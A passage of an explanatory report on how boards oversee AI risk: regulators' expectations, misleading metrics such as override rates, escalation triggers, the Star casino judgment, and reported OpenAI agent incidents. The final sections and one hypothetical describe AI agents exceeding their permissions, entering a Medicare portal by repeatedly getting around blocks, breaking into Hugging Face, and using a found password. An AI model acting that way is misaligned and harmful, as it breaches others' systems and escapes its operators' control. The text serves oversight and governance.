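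The OCC framework does deal directly with the quality of human review. According to Greenberg Traurig's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework For Generative And Agentic Systems* (2026), a reviewer may need expertise, information, capacity and the authority to reject or halt an action, and approving large volumes may undermine oversight. Including capacity is useful because it covers workload. A hurried claims handler could have the expertise and authority but still lack the capacity to review properly. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) adds that validating a system once may not be enough when its behaviour changes with updates or prompts, which is much the same point the Australian regulator makes. The OCC used AI to prepare the framework and notes that a human reviewed, edited and approved the content. Like the insurer's directors,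 readers cannot tell how much the review caught.

In practice, American banks learn from examiners' questions what supervisors want. CNA's *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, a Reuters report from June 2026 based on unnamed sources, describes routine examinations in which banks have to map their AI use in areas such as lending and sanctions screening and show that they have kill switches and human oversight. By October, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026), examiners were also asking how banks limit AI agents, audit their decisions and shut them down. A board has a problem if its management cannot answer these questions, whatever the legal status of the framework.

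British guidance still gives the board a role. The Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, applies to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. The regulator expects the board to set an appetite for model risk and receive regular reports on how the bank compares with it. The statement's definition of a model includes those with non-numerical outputs, so it can cover a language model that drafts text, whereas the American definition covers only quantitative estimates. SS1/23 is a supervisory expectation, and its application to a drafting tool still depends on the bank recognising the tool as a model.

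### Singapore

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, consulted on AI risk guidelines in November 2025. The draft made boards and senior management responsible for overseeing AI risk and asked firms to keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess the risk of each. Such guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's view of it.

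In *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece, Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB describes an approach that matches controls to risk. He argues that a bank should be able to explain which risk each human checkpoint controls. He also cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent. Pan works for a technology vendor and wants fewer approvals on low-risk work, but costs that high may tempt management to give reviewers less time.

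### Glass Lewis and ISS

Glass Lewis and ISS advise investors on how to vote, so their recommendations can lose a director votes. Glass Lewis has covered AI in its US guidelines since the 2025 edition. It wants companies that use or develop AI to disclose how their boards oversee it and how directors learn about it. It generally does not base its voting advice on AI oversight or disclosure when there has been no material incident. If poor oversight of AI has materially harmed shareholders, it reviews the board's conduct and may recommend voting against the directors responsible.

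ISS relies on a general rule in its American policy. In extraordinary circumstances, it recommends votes against directors for material failures of risk oversight, and a serious AI failure could qualify. Both policies are set for investors and are not regulation, and the penalty usually comes after the harm. They press companies to publish something about AI oversight but have little effect on what management puts in the board's papers.

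### Which demands recur

| Source and status | Inventory | Reporting frequency | Triggers | Reviewer competence | Assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| APRA letter: supervisory expectation | AI tools and uses | No interval | Clearly defined, tied to resilience | Staff training; human involvement in high-risk decisions | Risk and audit teams able to assess AI; continuous monitoring |
| APRA and ASIC paper: mostly participants' views | Map of critical suppliers | No interval | Decisions made and tested before an incident | Not covered | Evidence from exercises |
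| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26: law, not yet applicable | Not required by these articles | No board report | Stop use and notify if there is a serious risk | Competence, training, authority, support | Monitoring and logs; no independent check of reviewers |
| UK Provision 29: comply or explain | None | At least yearly | None | Not covered | Board's own declaration |
| Federal Reserve guidance: non-binding, excludes generative AI | Common practice | No board report | Response when performance drifts | Expertise for those who challenge models | Validation; audit where it is involved |
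| OCC framework: examiners' aid | May be complete | Based on risk | Thresholds scaled to consequences | Expertise, information, capacity, authority | Testing and audit scaled to risk |
| UK SS1/23: supervisory expectation | All models | Regular reports to board | Limits set through risk appetite | Expertise for validators | Independent validation and internal audit |
| Singapore draft: guidelines | AI uses | No fixed interval | In proportion to risk | Human oversight in proportion to risk | Testing and monitoring |
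| Glass Lewis and ISS: investor policy | None | None | Advice against directors after serious failure | Directors' knowledge (Glass Lewis) | None |

Financial regulators agree most closely on the inventory and on continued checking after a system goes live. Triggers are nearly as common, though only the Australian texts clearly make them a matter for the board. Reporting frequency is the least specified. Provision 29 requires a yearly review and the British bank statement calls for regular reports, but most of the others leave the interval to the company, as Delaware does.

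The EU Act and the American examiners' framework are the most specific about reviewers. Under both, a reviewer should have skill, time, information and the power to refuse. No source in the table sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that reviewers should catch.

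## What an AI risk report contains and what its numbers can hide

Regulators leave most of the contents of the board's paper to the company, so management decides what goes into it. Two general frameworks can guide that choice. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) is the central part of a voluntary framework that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology is now revising. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI, and a company can seek certification against it. The outline in iTeh Standards' *Information technology* lists monitoring, measurement, internal audit and a review by management. A board paper needs an inventory with risk levels and owners, indicators with limits, incidents, suppliers, overdue fixes, and a statement of what management doesn't know. Together the two frameworks cover most of this, but neither supplies a ready-made paper.

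### The inventory, its owners and the risk levels

The AI inventory comes first because most other figures in the report are counts of items on that list. Staff usually compile it from purchasing records, the IT department's software register and a questionnaire to department heads. Those sources miss AI features added by software updates and chatbots that teams use through personal accounts. A department head who expects that listing a tool will lead to a risk assessment and a three-month delay also has a reason to call it "analytics" and leave it off. APRA found that many firms lacked technical barriers to stop staff using AI tools outside approved controls, and relied mainly on written policy or on checks after the event.

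Audits of public bodies suggest how incomplete these lists can be. ClearPoint Strategy's *NIST AI RMF Explained*, a software vendor's guide, cites a US Government Accountability Office review in which only 5 of 20 federal agencies had reported complete and accurate information about their AI uses. It also cites the New York State Comptroller, who reported in April 2025 that the state's IT office had no inventory of the AI systems that state bodies were using. Auditors found these gaps by checking more than the lists, but a director normally sees only the list. The report should therefore give the number of systems on the inventory alongside the number that staff found by another route, such as network traffic or expense claims. If no unlisted systems ever turn up, probably nobody is looking for them.

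Each system also needs a named owner. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (2026) proposes seven indicators for hospitals that run AI agents, including the share of agents with a named owner in the registry, the number running without active ownership or approval, and the share operating outside their approved configuration. A manager can easily bring the ownership figure to 100% by entering the same executive's name for every agent. The figure also leaves out agents that were never registered. The count of agents without active ownership or approval can include them, but only if somebody searches the running software. An owner who has left the company will also look valid until somebody compares the registry with the payroll.

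The owner usually sets the risk level, with some challenge from the risk function, and a low rating means less testing and paperwork for the owner. The hypothetical insurer might rate its claims tool "medium" because a person reads every letter, which assumes that the reader catches the tool's mistakes. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) suggests recording the risk level both before and after controls. If the claims tool is high-risk before controls and medium after, a director can see how much the lower rating depends on the claims handlers.

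More information disappears when staff combine the ratings. *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk* (Witte, 2026), a draft NIST publication, explains how risk registers kept at lower levels can feed a single risk profile for the whole enterprise. Senior people need that profile, but a summary such as "38 of 40 AI systems within limits" is useless to them unless it names the two exceptions. Those could be a canteen chatbot and a meeting summariser, or one could be the tool that decides claims.

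### Indicators and their limits

Campos and colleagues pair indicators of how large a risk is with indicators of how well the controls work. They wrote for frontier AI developers, but the method also suits an insurer. The company first sets a risk tolerance, the most harm it will accept. The measured size of the risk then determines how strong the controls must be.

Suppose the insurer has extended its drafting tool, which now drafts 10,000 claim decisions a month, and the board decides that no more than 50 wrong decisions a month may reach customers. If the tool gets 4% of drafts wrong, reviewers must catch 350 of the 400 errors, or 87.5%. They need to catch only 75 of 125, or 60%, if the error rate is 1.25%. A limit on the tool's error rate makes little sense without a matching minimum for the share of errors reviewers catch.

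Management can weaken a limit by proposing it after seeing the results and setting it well above them. A board that approves limits should ask what harm each one permits and what management will do when a system crosses it. NIST's *Measure*, a page of suggested actions that accompanies the framework, advises companies to define acceptable limits together with the corrections that follow a breach. It also suggests recording the metrics that staff considered and did not use. Directors could ask for that list once a year, since an indicator may be in the report because it always looks healthy.

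An average can hide poor results for one group, as it did with the insurer's old flood policy. NIST recommends looking beyond averages for pockets of failure where the consequences could be significant. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes a system for assessing applicants in which the component that transcribes their speech makes more errors for some applicants and in some technical conditions, so the component that evaluates them may be inadequate for those people. A report can show the worst group's result beside the average, but management still chooses the groups and could include old flood policies under "property". Small groups need counts as well as percentages, since one wrong letter out of five is 20%.

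### Incidents, suppliers and overdue fixes

Incident counts depend on staff logging incidents. If the number falls from 30 to 12 in a quarter, the tool may have improved, or staff may have logged fewer incidents after a manager asked why his team had the most entries. Campos and colleagues warn that incentives to pass on good news at each level can leave senior management with a small fraction of the relevant information.

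Near misses, errors that someone caught before they did harm, help directors interpret the incident count. A rise in near misses while incidents stay flat is often good news, because people are noticing and recording problems. When both fall and the workload hasn't changed, directors should ask how many teams logged nothing. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* (2026) treats near-miss analysis, override recording and the use of complaints as indicators of whether an organisation learns from feedback. The claims handler who deleted a false exclusion had a near miss, but the insurer learned nothing from it because the handler opened the next file without reporting the error.

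The definition of an incident matters as much as the willingness to report one. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes NIST's plans to extend its incident guidance, with one part on cybersecurity incidents involving AI and possibly another on misuse and malfunction. A technically secure system can still do harm through incorrect output. The insurer's log has categories for handler error and system outage but no obvious place for a faulty draft.

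Complaints may only partly fill that gap. Customers have no reason to protect the claims division, but *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) points out that people may not object because they don't know the procedure or fear that objecting will count against them. It recommends reading the number of objections alongside the time taken to handle them, the share that led to a correction, and how often the same problem returned.

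Supplier data comes from the contract register and from what suppliers choose to disclose. The register can hide concentration. The insurer might buy claims, fraud and pricing software from three companies that all run on one language model, so if that model failed, all three products would stop. APRA expects firms to map their suppliers' suppliers (fourth parties), and found that few had shown robust contingency plans or tested how they would replace a critical AI provider. For each high-risk system, the report should name the underlying model, give the date it last changed, and state whether staff have practised working without it.

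The number of overdue fixes comes from a log of problems found through audits, tests and incidents. A manager can lower it without fixing anything, by moving a deadline or closing an item as an accepted risk, so the report should show the original deadline and how many times it has moved. The report should also name the serious items, because a count treats a missing signature the same as a tool that invents policy exclusions. *A Mathematical Framework for Legacy, Governance, and Decision Integrity in Enterprise AI* lists undocumented exceptions among its signs of unresolved risk, but these won't appear in the log.

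### What a 1% override rate can mean

The insurer's staff review each of the 10,000 drafts, and the board's report gives an override rate of 1%. That is the share of AI outputs that reviewers change or reject, so handlers changed 100 drafts that month. A director could easily conclude that the tool is right 99% of the time. The same figure fits two very different months:

| | Weak review | Strong review |
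|---|---|---|
| Drafts | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Error rate of the tool | 4% | 1.25% |
| Wrong drafts | 400 | 125 |
| Detection rate of reviewers | 25% | 80% |
| Wrong drafts caught | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong decisions sent to customers | 300 | 25 |
| **Override rate in the report** | **1%** | **1%** |

The insurer stays within the board's limit of 50 wrong decisions a month if review is strong and exceeds it sixfold if review is weak, but the directors see the same report in both cases.

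If reviewers never reject a correct draft, the override rate is the error rate multiplied by the detection rate. An override rate of 1% could mean that the tool gets 4% of drafts wrong and reviewers catch 25% of those errors, or that it gets 1.25% wrong and they catch 80%. Directors cannot work out the error rate or the detection rate from the override rate alone.

In practice reviewers also reject some drafts that were right, which adds another unknown. If *e* is the error rate, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, meaning the share of correct drafts that reviewers wrongly reject, then:

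override rate = *e* × *d* + (1 − *e*) × *f*

Suppose handlers paid no attention and changed 100 drafts at random. With a 4% error rate, about four of those drafts would have been wrong, and about 396 errors would go out. The report would still show that handlers changed 1% of drafts.

Following the rate over time doesn't solve the problem. If it drops to 0.5%, the tool may be making half as many errors, and reviewers who still catch 25% of them miss 150. Or the tool may be as bad as before, while tired reviewers catch half as many errors and miss 350. Management will be tempted to report the drop as an improvement, and may believe it is one.

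A higher override rate isn't necessarily better either. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes between how well a person can tell errors from sound output and how much evidence they want before accepting something. A manager can raise the override rate by telling staff to be stricter. If the insurer's handlers then caught half of the 400 errors but also rejected 5% of the 9,600 correct drafts, the override rate would rise to 6.8%. Of the 680 changes, 480 would be to letters that were already right, and 200 wrong letters would still go out.

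Real override rates are just as hard to interpret. Spanish police use software called VioGén to score the risk that a woman who has reported violence will suffer it again, and they may overrule the score. *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024), a New York Times report in The Star, gives officials' estimate that police accept the score about 95% of the time, and Eticas' outside audit, *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén*, gives the same figure. According to the interior ministry, about 8% of women whom the software rated at negligible risk and 14% of those at low risk have reported further harm. In 55 of the 98 killings that a judicial review examined, the software had rated the woman at negligible or low risk. Killings are a tiny fraction of the cases, and these figures don't show that an attentive officer would have foreseen them.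 But a minister who saw only the 5% override rate would not have known about the killings or the further harm.

At the other extreme, *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that 92% of 7,098 drug interaction warnings at one hospital were overridden. Doctors may be right to dismiss many of these warnings, because such systems tend to produce too many clinically inappropriate alerts, but the high rate could also reflect careless prescribing. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* adds duplicate messages, known exceptions and awkward timing to the possible reasons, and advises managers against relying on a single override rate.

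The override rate is more useful once the company has measured the tool's error rate separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on AI in software development, proposes comparing the two and argues that an operator who never overrides a machine with a known error rate is not reviewing. By the formula above, the detection rate can't be higher than the override rate divided by the error rate, because false alarms can only add to the override rate. If specialists checked a random sample of the insurer's drafts and found 4% of them wrong, its reviewers would be catching at most a quarter of the errors. To measure detection directly, the company needs a seeded-error test, which hides known errors among ordinary work.

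### Three reassuring figures

Reports often support the override rate with training completion figures, a statement that a person reviews every decision, and a satisfaction score. Even when all three are accurate, directors may learn very little from them about errors.

The company's learning software records training completion. Line managers know the figure is monitored, and they can bring it to 100% by reminding staff until everyone has clicked through the course. The figure would be more informative if the course tested the skill. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends training reviewers on cases known to be wrong, and a report could give the share of those cases that trainees spotted. Even that share may overstate how many errors they would catch at work, because people expect mistakes in a training exercise.

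The claim that a human reviews every decision usually rests on workflow software that will not release a letter until a handler clicks "approve". The figure is therefore 100% by design, and would stay there even if handlers approved drafts without reading them. Workload is more informative. If ten handlers share 10,000 drafts over twenty working days, each has 50 a day. With two hours a day for the task, that is less than two and a half minutes per draft, including the time to open the customer's policy. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* suggests reporting the median review time against the time available, along with the length of the queue. A long review time doesn't prove care, since a handler may leave a draft open while doing something else, but a median of eleven seconds would show that at least half the drafts were not properly reviewed.

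User satisfaction surveys mostly measure whether the tool is quick and pleasant to use. Handlers who trust the drafts and approve them quickly will probably be very satisfied. *TVS Sidekick* (2025) describes how the logistics company TVS SCS UK, which was building its AI management around ISO/IEC 42001, tracks use of its assistant by department, job title and type of question. The company reasonably treats those figures as a starting point for measures of performance and safety, but they are misleading when a board report includes nothing more. Customer satisfaction has a different weakness. A policyholder who receives a polite, fluent refusal citing an exclusion has little reason to suspect that the exclusion doesn't exist.

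### What management does not know

Under NIST's framework, a company should document the risks that it will not or cannot measure, and NIST's accompanying advice is to record the reasons. ISO/IEC 42001 has a partial equivalent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, a company must list every control in the standard's main annex and justify including or excluding it. Directors could use that list to see which controls management decided to do without, but not whether the controls on it work.

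Executives are the only source for this part of the report, and they have the most to lose from it. Admitting that nobody has measured how well the reviewers catch errors looks worse than a green rating, especially if another division has one. So executives usually write that AI is a fast-moving field. A useful entry is specific enough for directors to act on: "We do not know what share of wrong drafts our reviewers catch. We could find out in six weeks." If directors criticise whoever writes such an entry, next quarter's report will probably show a green rating even if nobody has measured the reviewers.

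### A one-page model report

The insurer's audit committee could receive the following page. All the figures are invented.

**AI risk report, July to September**

| Part | This quarter | Last quarter or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | 64 systems listed; a search of network and expense records found 9 more | 58 listed; 5 more found |
| High-risk systems and owners | Claims drafting (head of claims), fraud scoring (head of fraud), home pricing (chief actuary). Claims drafting is medium-risk after controls if human review works, which nobody has tested | Same systems and owners |
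| Claims drafts that reviewers changed | 300 of 30,000 (1%) | 1.1% |
| Worst policy type | Old flood policy: 22 of 120 drafts (18%). The head of claims withdrew the tool from this policy on 31 August | Limit 2%: **breach** |
| Incidents and near misses | 14 incidents; 41 near misses besides the changed drafts; 6 of 17 teams logged nothing | 9 incidents; 52 near misses; 4 teams logged nothing |
| Suppliers | One model supports two of the three high-risk systems. The supplier changed it on 4 August without notice. Staff have not practised working without it | Same dependence |
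| Overdue fixes | 5, one of them serious: the supplier's contract still gives no right to notice of model changes (due in March; deadline moved twice) | 4, one serious |
| Not known | The share of drafts that are wrong; the share of wrong drafts that reviewers catch; whether 12 products from outside suppliers contain AI | Same |
| Decisions for the committee | Approve a limit of 50 wrong decisions a month reaching customers. Fund a test of the reviewers, without which nobody can tell whether the insurer meets it | |

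A single page suits a committee that has little time for AI, but a short report can hide problems. The claims problem originally disappeared because a template had room for only one figure. The model page reduces that risk by keeping the same rows every quarter, naming the worst case and including a "not known" row that management can't drop without the committee's agreement. Any director who wants the full inventory and incident list should be able to see them. A bank with 200 high-risk models couldn't fit them on one page, so its committee would need time for a longer paper.

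Quarterly reporting matches the committee's meetings and gives small groups time to build up enough cases for meaningful numbers. The old flood policy accounts for about 60 drafts a month, so two extra errors would move its monthly rate by more than three percentage points. A yearly report would be too slow, because a supplier can change the model several times between reports. Directors can review the limits once a year, when they should also go through the whole inventory. They need to hear about a serious failure before the next quarterly report, so the company also needs escalation triggers, which are conditions fixed in advance that send a matter to directors straight away.

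## How serious AI problems reach the board

The hypothetical insurer might adopt this rule: "If more than 2% of the drafts under any policy type are wrong in a month, or if an AI system does something nobody authorised, the head of risk must tell the chief executive and the chair of the audit committee within 24 hours." The directors would still have to settle who decides whether either condition has been met, who may switch the tool off in the meantime, and what the audit committee hears afterwards.

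### From the trigger to the report back

The person who decides whether the trigger has been met should not be someone who would look bad if it has. The head of claims guessed that the eleven wrong drafts were "isolated", and would probably have decided that they did not merit a phone call. A risk officer outside her division is a safer choice. The rule can also count doubtful cases as meeting the trigger, because a false alarm takes only ten minutes of the committee chair's time.

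The 24 hours should start when anyone in the company learns the basic facts. If they start when the investigation ends, management can take three months to investigate and still report on time. The first message can therefore be short and incomplete, as long as it covers what happened, what is still running and when more information will follow.

The escalation procedure should name each recipient and a deputy. An instruction to "inform senior management" can be met by emailing five people, each of whom assumes that another will act. The chair and the chief executive should get the message at the same time, so that neither has to pass it on to the other.

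The power to stop the system should sit well below the board. A duty manager at the insurer should be able to switch off the drafting tool without asking permission, because the worst result is that handlers write their own letters for a day. Someone more senior should decide when to restart it, because a growing queue will put the manager under pressure to do so. Stopping is harder at a bank whose software blocks fraudulent payments, because switching it off lets fraud through. That bank has to decide in advance what would replace the software.

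Finally, the committee should receive a written report within a couple of weeks on the cause, the customers affected and whether other systems have the same fault. It should then decide whether to close the matter. The claims handler who spotted the problem should also hear the outcome, or she may not report the next one.

### Harm, breached limits and surprise

A trigger based on harm is the easiest to explain to a board, but it is also the last to go off, after a customer has already lost money. The insurer's eleven drafts would not have set it off, because a handler corrected each one before sending it.

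The 2% limit would have worked, since 18% of the drafts under the old flood policy were wrong. But in so small a group, two errors in a month would also breach it, so the insurer might require at least three errors. The limit also works only if handlers notice the errors.

The third kind of trigger is surprise, when a system does something nobody authorised. Suppose the insurer uses an AI agent to collect weather records for flood claims, and the agent logs in to a supplier's system with a password it found in an old email. No customer is worse off and no tracked percentage has changed, but the company has learned that it was wrong about what the agent would do. In *The Board's Role in an AI Incident*, an article for NACD members, Brown (2026) wants boards to document their escalation thresholds so that ambiguous failures of this kind are not overlooked.

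Surprise triggers work only if someone has written down what the agent is allowed to do, because staff can't otherwise recognise an unauthorised action. Software that acts thousands of times a day will also produce many small oddities. The insurer could log most of them and call the chair only when an agent got round a control or entered someone else's system.

### What Star's executives did not pass on

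The fullest recent judgment on failed escalation is *ASIC v Bekier*, in which Justice Michael Lee of Australia's Federal Court ruled on liability on 5 March 2026. ASIC, the Australian conduct regulator, had sued eleven directors and executives of the casino operator Star Entertainment Group in December 2022 under section 180(1) of the Corporations Act, which requires care and diligence. Unlike a shareholder suing in Delaware, ASIC did not have to prove bad faith.

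Suncity was Star's largest junket, a business that brings wealthy gamblers to a casino. Its turnover at Star was about A$5.9 billion in the 2019 financial year, according to ASIC's *Federal Court finds two Star Entertainment senior executives breached duties* (2026), and it had a private gaming room there called Salon 95. Bolza's news agency report *Ex-Star boss in breach over 'dysfunctional' culture* describes cash arriving at the service desk in blue cooler bags and junket staff hiding from the cameras under blankets.

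*Australian Securities and Investments Commission v Bekier (Penalty Judgment)* (Lee, 2026) records what Star's chief executive, Matthias Bekier, knew and when. By 16 May 2018 he had read an email with alarming facts about Suncity's conduct in Salon 95. On 10 July he received a full KPMG report, which showed that Star did not ask where junket operators and their funders got their money. When the board met on 26 July, the only written information in its papers on Suncity and Salon 95 was a reference in Bekier's own report from May.

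Management also resisted KPMG's findings. In May, it was still reviewing them and thought it might contest some, but it had accepted them by the audit committee's meeting on 16 August. In a public inquiry hearing transcribed in the NSW Independent Casino Commission's *Review of The Star* (2022), Bekier said he had been frustrated by what he perceived as unhelpful explanations from KPMG's partners. Such resistance can delay an outside report by nearly three months, even if nobody hides it.

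In mid-2019 the press reported allegations about Suncity and Crown, a rival casino company. When a newspaper asked Bekier that August why Star still used Suncity, he answered "Why not?" By the time the board met a week later, Bekier also knew of police exclusions and overseas contraventions connected with Suncity. The board had a paper on the Crown allegations, but the paper left out the substance of what Paula Martin, Star's general counsel and company secretary, knew about Suncity.

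The third matter concerned what Star told its bank. Customers were using China UnionPay cards to pay for gambling, which the card scheme prohibited. *Section 180 in action* (2026), an account by the law firm Mallesons, explains that the charges were disguised as hotel and entertainment expenses. ASIC knew of more than A$900 million that customers had obtained this way between 2013 and 2019. In November 2019 Martin approved an email to the bank that Lee called "badly misleading", and she did not make sure that Bekier or the board knew what was in it. In March 2020 Bekier read a letter stating that the transactions had no gambling component. He accepted in court that he knew this was false, but he never asked to see what Star had told the bank.

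Directors, meanwhile, mostly read about a functioning compliance programme, according to Mondaq's *Star decision key learnings for the employment and safety context*.

At least three executives knew a good deal about Suncity: Bekier, Martin and Gregory Hawkins, who ran the Sydney casino. Hawkins admitted that he had not told the board what he knew at either the 2018 or the 2019 meeting. Martin testified that she had believed the business was dealing with the risks. The court did not accept that one executive's knowledge excused another's silence. Corrs Chambers Westgarth's *Governance accountability after ASIC v Bekier & Ors* concludes from the case that a general counsel owes duties to the company and so cannot leave it to the chief executive to tell the board.

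### Why the non-executive directors won

Lee dismissed the claims against all seven former non-executive directors. Under Australian law, directors may rely on what management tells them without verifying it, unless they know, or should have learned by exercising care, something that would make a prudent director suspicious.

ASIC's case against the non-executives also conflicted with its case against the executives. As Ashurst's *When Management Fails the Board* (2026) explains, ASIC argued that the executives had kept important information from the board and that the non-executives should have noticed the gap. Proving the first claim made the second harder to prove. ASIC tried to reconcile them by arguing that a reasonable director would have asked questions, discovered the facts and acted on them. Lee rejected this argument because it judged directors by information they never had.

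Their conduct in the litigation may have helped. None of the seven gave evidence at the trial, and only the former chair swore an affidavit, so ASIC had to rely mainly on documents.

Lee did not think the directors had done the job well. Their minutes showed little sustained questioning of management. The directors argued that they could not be expected to read board packs in full when the packs ran to hundreds of pages and sometimes arrived minutes before a meeting. Lee answered that directors must control how much they receive and when. He also commented on the use of AI to summarise such papers. In the penalty judgment, he stressed that clearing the directors "did not involve any endorsement" of the board's practices.

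On 17 June 2026 the court set the penalties for the two executives who had gone to trial. The other two had settled in 2025.

| Executive | Penalty | Ban on managing companies |
|---|---|---|
| Matthias Bekier, chief executive | A$700,000 | 6 years |
| Paula Martin, general counsel and later chief legal and risk officer | A$400,000 | 7 years |
| Gregory Hawkins, casino head (settled) | A$180,000 | 18 months |
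| Harry Theodore, later finance chief (settled) | A$60,000 | 9 months |

ASIC had asked for a A$1.3 million fine and an eight-year ban for Bekier, who proposed at most a A$240,000 fine and an 18-month ban. Lee would have fined him more than A$700,000 but had to keep the fine somewhat in line with the settlements. Clayton Utz's *ASIC v Bekier* adds that Martin did not oppose her ban and that she and Bekier are jointly liable for 45% of ASIC's costs. Both filed appeals on 14 July, according to ASIC's *Former Star Entertainment executives Mathias Bekier and Paula Martin disqualified* (2026), and no timetable was known when ASIC added that note. ASIC did not appeal against the ruling in favour of the non-executives, so that part of the case is over.

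### A reason not to be told

The result gives directors an awkward incentive not to hear about problems. If the head of risk calls the insurer's committee chair about the 18% error rate, the chair has a reason for suspicion and must look into it, but if nobody calls, she may rely on the green rating. On this reasoning, she is legally safer not being told, and a low trigger for alerting her mainly produces warnings that a court may later ask her about.

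The incentive is weaker than it first appears. Executives have the opposite incentive, since Bekier and Martin faced consequences for what they did not pass on. Star's non-executives spent more than three years as defendants and had their diligence publicly criticised. The Blue Bell case showed that in Delaware, the lack of any protocol for bringing warnings to the board can help a suit survive. But none of this gives a director much reason to prefer a sensitive trigger to an adequate one. This is a reason to define the trigger in numbers and permissions and have someone outside the boardroom apply it, so that directors do not decide case by case how much to be told.

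An officer worried about a penalty may also go too far and send the board everything. Ashurst reports a warning in the judgment about the temptation to "chuck everything in" to board packs. An escalated matter should therefore arrive on its own, by phone or in a separate note, and never be buried in the quarterly papers.

### Routes around management

At Star, Martin could bypass the chief executive because she had a direct line to the chairman, and every director could go to her for advice. She did not use that line to raise Suncity. When she became chief legal and risk officer, she also took over risk, compliance and internal audit, three functions that might otherwise have warned the board without going through her.

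Internal audit is a useful way around management only if the board committee, rather than an executive, appoints its head, sets its budget and hears its findings first. Direct access to the committee works better through regular scheduled meetings than through a right to request one. If the committee chair meets privately with the heads of audit and risk every quarter, neither has to explain why they asked for a meeting, and the chair can ask what they considered raising but left out.

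Whistleblowing lines let staff report concerns outside their own chain of managers, but most people think of them as a place to report wrongdoing by colleagues. The claims handler who deleted a false exclusion had seen only odd software and would not have called herself a whistleblower. The insurer could add a category for "the system did something strange" and send those reports to the risk function, with a copy to internal audit.

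A company cannot tell from a diagram whether these arrangements work. Brown recommends tabletop exercises, in which the people involved talk through an invented incident, to test the triggers, the committee's decisions and the readiness of the records. In their August paper, the Australian regulators also ask whether anyone has tested a firm's decisions under pressure. A good exercise for the insurer would start at six on a Friday evening, with the head of risk on a plane. The organisers would note whether the chair answered her phone and how long it took to find somebody who could switch the tool off.

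### Two timelines at OpenAI

Two incidents involving agents run by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, show where the time goes in practice.

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer, while researching medical spending. It retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI told the government it had found no evidence of access to patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the best dates, taken from government documents tabled in the Australian parliament on 23 November.

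The following month, agents in one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The dates below come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and from Fortune's reporting.

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Event | 19 June, Australian time | 11–13 July |
| Discovery by OpenAI | By 12 August | 20 July |
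| Notice to the organisation affected | 10 September | Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI had linked it to its agents |
| Public disclosure | 24 September, by the Australian government | 16 July, by Hugging Face; OpenAI's full report on 26 August |
| Notice to OpenAI's board | Apparently not public | Apparently not public |

Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives the figure most reports use, which counts from the American date of the break-in, 18 June, to the Australian date of the email. Within one time zone, the delay was just under 83 days. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI discovered the break-in, which it did only because the Hugging Face attack had prompted a review of earlier runs. The other 29 or more passed after its security team had recorded the incident. A 24-hour limit on telling the people affected would have cut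 the delay by about four weeks, but it would not have led OpenAI to discover the break-in sooner.

OpenAI says it meant to send a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a post on Bot Mutiny, an unsigned blog that collects press reports. OpenAI now accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. Its framework for reporting model misalignment, published on 16 September, puts cases that affect outsiders on a "Slow Track", with a first notice "as soon as possible" but no fixed deadline for it.

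The recipients were slow too. OpenAI's email arrived at 2.42 on a Thursday morning in an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, and nobody at the agency saw it until Friday afternoon. The prime minister's office learned of it nine days after it was sent. The agency checked the inbox once a day, which a single unannounced test message would have revealed.

The missing dates in the last row matter most for directors. Australia's acting prime minister met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in early September and said that Altman did not mention the incident. The security team had recorded it weeks earlier. The public record does not establish whether Altman or the board knew about it by then.

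Brown predicts that after an AI failure, people will ask the board why the system was allowed to act as it did, not whether the response was quick. In this case, though, much of the criticism was about the speed of the response. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters he was deeply disappointed by the delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

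### When agents act within hours

The Hugging Face attack lasted three days. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. Neither quarterly reporting nor a call to the chair within 24 hours could have helped during those days, because a director can do little about an attack in progress. The board makes its useful decisions earlier, when it approves which systems agents may reach, what stops them automatically and which engineer on duty may halt everything.

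Automatic stops look promising for cases like the Medicare one, in which, according to Albanese, the agent repeatedly got around blocks. A rule that suspends an agent the second time it tries to get around a block would not depend on someone's judgment in the middle of the night. But it would also interrupt a lot of legitimate work, because agents that read public websites routinely run into blocked pages, and the software would have to distinguish harmless retries from evasion.

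The quarterly paper is still useful for showing whether the faster arrangements work. For each escalated matter, it could give the time from event to discovery and the time from discovery to telling the chair, with the longest case shown separately. At OpenAI, discovery took nine days in one incident and up to nearly eight weeks in the other.

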